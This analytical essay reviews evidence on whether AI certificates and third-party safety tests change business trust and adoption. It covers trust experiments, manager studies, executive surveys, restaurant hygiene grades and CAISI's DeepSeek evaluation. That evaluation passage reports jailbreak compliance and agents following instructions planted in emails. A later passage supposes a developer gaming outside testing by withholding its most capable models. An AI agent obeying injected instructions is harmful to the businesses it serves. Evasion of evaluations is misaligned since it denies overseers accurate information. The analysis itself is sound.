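An experiment in Germany came closer to measuring use. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, asked 181 people to act as team leaders and rate three job applicants. After each rating, participants saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system and could revise their score. On average they moved only 6% of the way towards the recommendation. When told that an experienced colleague had verified the system's recommendations, they moved 33% of the way. Someone who first gave an applicant 40 points and then saw the AI give 70 would end up at about 50 instead of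 42.

In this experiment, the checker was a colleague who had looked at the recommendations themselves, whereas an outside safety tester examines a model for a couple of weeks and never sees what it later tells a customer. The result is probably better evidence for having staff review an AI system's output than for frontier testing.

### Experiments in which labels changed little

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to choose how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. One group had an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Another had an AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, the German inspection body. A third had an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and the rest had a certified human adviser.

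People gave the AI advisers an average of about €51,700 with no assurance, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Trust was slightly lower for the advisers with the certificate or the proof than for the one with no assurance. The human adviser received about €59,700, significantly more than the AI advisers as a group.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the mathematical proof could be anywhere from a loss of €3,000 to a gain of €12,000. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without it, which weakly suggests an effect that a larger sample might confirm.

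The descriptions participants read may partly explain why these results differ from de Almeida's. Tausch's team told people that the TÜV certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", while de Almeida's participants read only reassuring text. METR and UK AISI attach similar warnings to their findings, so an accurate description of a real safety test might persuade fewer people than the labels in the more encouraging experiments did. However, the studies also differed in country, product and the question participants were asked.

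Participants then learned that the imaginary investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years. This result changed their trust in the adviser far more than the certificate or the proof had. Tausch and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which about 71% of people who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. People may sincerely say that certificates matter to them and still ignore one when they decide.

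The effect of a safety seal also depends on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. If business buyers react the same way, a certificate from an authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up would increase trust most among customers who already trust those companies.

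A certificate's effect on trust may fade once people use the system. In a study summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, they trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant with it (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. Poor performance also disappointed people more when the system was certified, which reduced their trust in it. OwnYourAI sells advice on adopting AI, and its summary leaves out much of the method.

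The early drop in vigilance supports the sceptics' worry that people become careless once a system passes a test. The certificate also helped, by making people more likely to follow correct advice from an unreliable system.

The fading matters more for a company because a business usually tries a product before using it widely. By the end of a three-month trial, its own results will probably count for more than any certificate, so a test result would have most of its influence earlier, when the company decides which products to try.

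### Better choices without more use

Information about quality can help buyers without making them buy more. *When Life Gives You AI* tested this in a simulated market for AI systems, with small cash rewards for correct answers. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether to approve a loan. For each one, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them "lemons" that performed badly.

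*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* compared participants who had no information about the AI systems with others who saw each system's accuracy score. The scores could mislead, because a system could score well and still rest on poor data. Seeing them did not lead people to hand over more decisions to AI, but it did lead them to choose far fewer low-quality systems, or "lemons". As a result, their earnings rose significantly, except when lemons made up most of the market.

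A final group saw both accuracy and data quality in a market where bad systems were common. They could identify a good system with certainty, and they used AI significantly more than people with no information. But they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to AI, although a good system would have been right 90% of the time, and they earned about a fifth less than they could have. The researchers suggest that people overrate their own judgement, like to stay in control or distrust AI for reasons that a score does not address.

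A published safety test is closer to the partial information in this experiment than to the full information, because it covers only some dangers. If companies respond as these participants did, testing would mainly change which models they choose. Suppose 100 companies use AI and 30 of them have picked a model with a serious flaw. If a published test moved 25 of those to a better model, the benefit would be large, but a survey would still find 100 companies using AI.

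### Experiments with managers

Three experiments recruited managers, who are closer to the people making business decisions. None tested the effect of a third-party safety result, but each changed what managers knew about AI and then recorded what they said they would do.

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three short videos. The videos presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies. The video about displaced workers cut managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, about the size of the label effect in de Almeida's largest experiment but in the opposite direction. The productivity video had no significant effect on average.

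More than 70% of these managers already felt positive about AI before watching anything, which probably explains why good news added so little. A reassuring safety test could also add little, while an alarming one might have more effect. The productivity video did make managers who knew little about AI more willing to promote it, so a good test result might have a similar effect on companies that have barely started using AI.

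Domin and Klawitter (2025), in *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers’ Ethical Decision-Making*, studied how managers react when told that an AI system is too risky. They asked 955 people with management experience to imagine working for a company that builds AI for clients. The company's rules forbade releasing anything with too much ethical risk, but it had already spent heavily on the system. The technology team told half of the participants that the system had "too much ethical risk" and the other half that its risk score was 25%, above the company's limit of 20%.

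On a scale from 1 to 10, managers who saw the number rated their likelihood of releasing the system at 3.87 on average, compared with 4.65 for those who got only the verbal warning. Among managers who saw the number, 25% gave as their main reason that the risk was close enough to the limit, compared with 47% of those who didn't see it. Showing managers a figure alongside a published limit seems to make it harder for them to justify ignoring a warning, though many still leaned towards breaking the rule.

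The score in that experiment came from inside the company. Every version of the story had a system over the limit, so the study didn't test whether a good score would have increased use. Domin works for IBM, and a technology ethics laboratory that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame supported the research. With those caveats, it is the best experimental evidence that a test result expressed as a clear number can make managers use doubtful AI less.

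Rules about AI may also discourage managers from using it. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) gave more than a thousand American managers information about proposed AI regulations. The managers then rated safety, privacy and bias as more important but were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on training staff and buying software.

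This fits poorly with OpenAI's claim that widespread adoption requires strong safeguards. But the managers had only read about rules that might apply to them. They hadn't seen any product made safer or easier to compare, and the study came out before ChatGPT made generative AI familiar in most offices. A testing law that applied only to the largest developers would also put few direct duties on the managers' own companies.

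### What executives tell surveys

In an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives worldwide, 59% cited security and compliance as top barriers to expanding their use of AI agents, IT-Online reported in 2026. Security and compliance include leaked customer records, staff permissions and industry rules, so the result is not clear evidence of demand for independent assurance, though supporters of testing can read it that way. For most of these concerns, a company would look to a SOC 2 report or its own checks, and a METR report on whether a model can automate AI research would not help much.

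The same executives expected to have 38% more agents in use by 2027, and 77% said that adoption was already outpacing their ability to govern it. In the previous year, their organisations had an average of 54 incidents with AI agents that a person had to correct, and about nine of these (17%) took more than four hours to contain. Companies were still expanding despite these worries and incidents, so the barrier slows some projects but does not stop adoption overall.

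IBM also reports that organisations that build controls into their AI systems deploy 16 times as many agents as those that govern them by hand. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it has an interest in that finding. Deploying many agents could also lead companies to build in controls, since they can't supervise thousands of agents by hand.

People's stated trust in AI does not match how thoroughly it has been tested very closely. In SAS's *Study: Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards* (2025), 48% of respondents reported "complete trust" in generative AI and 33% in AI agents, but only 18% did in traditional AI. If trust came from careful testing, one would expect the reverse order, because banks and insurers have validated older statistical models for years, and generative AI is newer and harder to test. SAS sells analytics software, including the traditional kind,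 so this result is not obviously self-serving.

Confidence among companies that use AI agents fell between July and August 2026, according to surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, dropped from 75% to 56%. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

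The two surveys had different respondents, all VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, 53% of whom had the final say on AI purchases, up from 44% in July. Plumb points out that confidence also fell among those decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. But the two groups probably differed in other ways too. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% that month, and companies rarely change their software that fast. The drop in confidence may be real, but its size is doubtful.

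VentureBeat did not establish why companies had become more cautious. The survey came before Dario Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace of development, so the essay can't explain the change. The Hugging Face hack came to light in July, which fits the timing. If the hack did reduce use, that would be an effect of a failure during testing, not of a published test result.

The survey also shows why companies hesitate to rely on their own tests. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before launch, 61% said that in the past year at least one feature had passed internal testing and then failed in front of customers. Fairly good tests could produce this result, because a company that launches 50 features a year, each with a 2% chance of failing after a pass, has about a 64% chance of at least one such failure. Only 11% of respondents expected safety and policy evaluation to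 be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, while 30% chose human review.

National statistics show slower change. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and use at work is rising gradually. More than 60% of firms in computing and publishing use it. Merritt and colleagues found that about three-quarters of managers said their teams used AI at least weekly. This figure is much higher partly because they recruited people from an online panel, whereas the Census Bureau's figures cover all kinds of businesses, including many small ones.

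Testing does not easily explain the gap in AI use between industries. A publisher and a building firm can buy the same models and read the same system cards, yet their use of AI differs greatly, probably mostly because they do different kinds of work. Testing might still have raised use a little in every industry, but that would not be visible in these figures.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. A company that has seen no financial benefit from AI has a reason to limit its use that safety testing can't remove. Testing could matter more for a company that expects a large benefit but fears a disaster, like the hesitant retailer in the earlier example.

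### Chinese models after a bad review

Chinese models come close to a real-world trial of whether a critical test result changes how much companies use a model. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When evaluators used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents running on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This second weakness matters to ordinary businesses because an agent that reads customers' emails could follow instructions hidden in one of them.

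More than a year later, on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* describes startups and large companies adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

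Nobody has published figures showing that use fell after CAISI's evaluation, and the House report describes companies still adopting the models. A bad result from the government's own testers had a better chance of affecting use than a good one, but it does not seem to have deterred many companies.

The evidence has gaps. Use of Chinese models was already growing before the evaluation, and it might have grown faster without it. Some companies may have read the findings and chosen an American model without announcing it. The committee chairs wanted to restrict Chinese models, so they had reason to emphasise how widely companies use them, and a few well-known examples don't show how many companies do.

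Companies could also have had sensible reasons to keep using Chinese models. A business that downloads a model's weights can run it on its own servers, add its own filters and limit what its agents may do, which reduces some of the dangers CAISI found. A company that saves $400,000 a year with a Chinese model will keep it unless it expects the weaknesses to cost more than it saves. Some buyers may have discounted the findings because CAISI is part of a government that openly wants American AI to win.

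The House chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a purchasing rule, like the preference already in GSA's contract clause, changes what contractors may use whether or not their managers find the test results persuasive.

### Website seals and restaurant grades

Certificates for other products have a longer record, and one of the best-known results is discouraging. The economist Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compared websites with and without TRUSTe's privacy seal, using independent data on which sites sent spam or spread harmful software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

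Edelman blamed lax checking, which makes a seal most attractive to sites that need one to look respectable. Suppose 10% of 900 honest sites and 30% of 100 dishonest sites buy a seal. Then 90 honest and 30 dishonest sites are certified, so a quarter of certified sites are dishonest, compared with about 8% of the rest. If the certifier rejected nine in ten dishonest applicants, only 3 of the 93 certified sites would be dishonest, and customers would be right to prefer them.

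A seal can influence customers whether or not it deserves to. Tausch and colleagues cite research in which seals raised shoppers' trust in online stores, and work from the early years of internet shopping in which a seal covering business and security practices led people to expect better products. Higher use after certification therefore doesn't prove that the certificate did any good, and the same caution applies to the audits under the White House accord.

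Restaurant hygiene grades are more encouraging. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest inspection. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and that customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. *When Life Gives You AI* cites this research as evidence that prominent grades improve restaurants' practices and move customers towards better restaurants.

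Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness, but later work did not support this finding. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed in 2019 that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and that the same apparent improvement occurred in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The change in customers' behaviour is therefore better established than the benefit to their health.

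According to the same review of past research, hospital report cards influenced patients' choices but had the worse side effect of encouraging providers to select lower-risk patients, which protects a score without improving care. An AI developer could do something similar by giving outside testers its least risky models and keeping the most capable ones for internal use.

The Los Angeles cards had several features that AI testing lacks. Public inspectors graded each restaurant on the same scale, customers could see the grade before sitting down, and anyone put off by a C could usually eat somewhere else nearby. Results for AI models are scattered through long system cards, and the testers, tasks and time spent testing differ. When METR reported on four developers together, it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

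Diners also had a personal reason to read the cards, because they were the ones who would get sick. Businesses have a similar interest in whether a model leaks their records or obeys instructions hidden in an email, but much less in whether it knows how to make a pathogen. A published grade for how often models leak records or obey hidden instructions, on one scale for every vendor, would be the closest AI equivalent of the restaurant cards and the grade most likely to change what companies buy.
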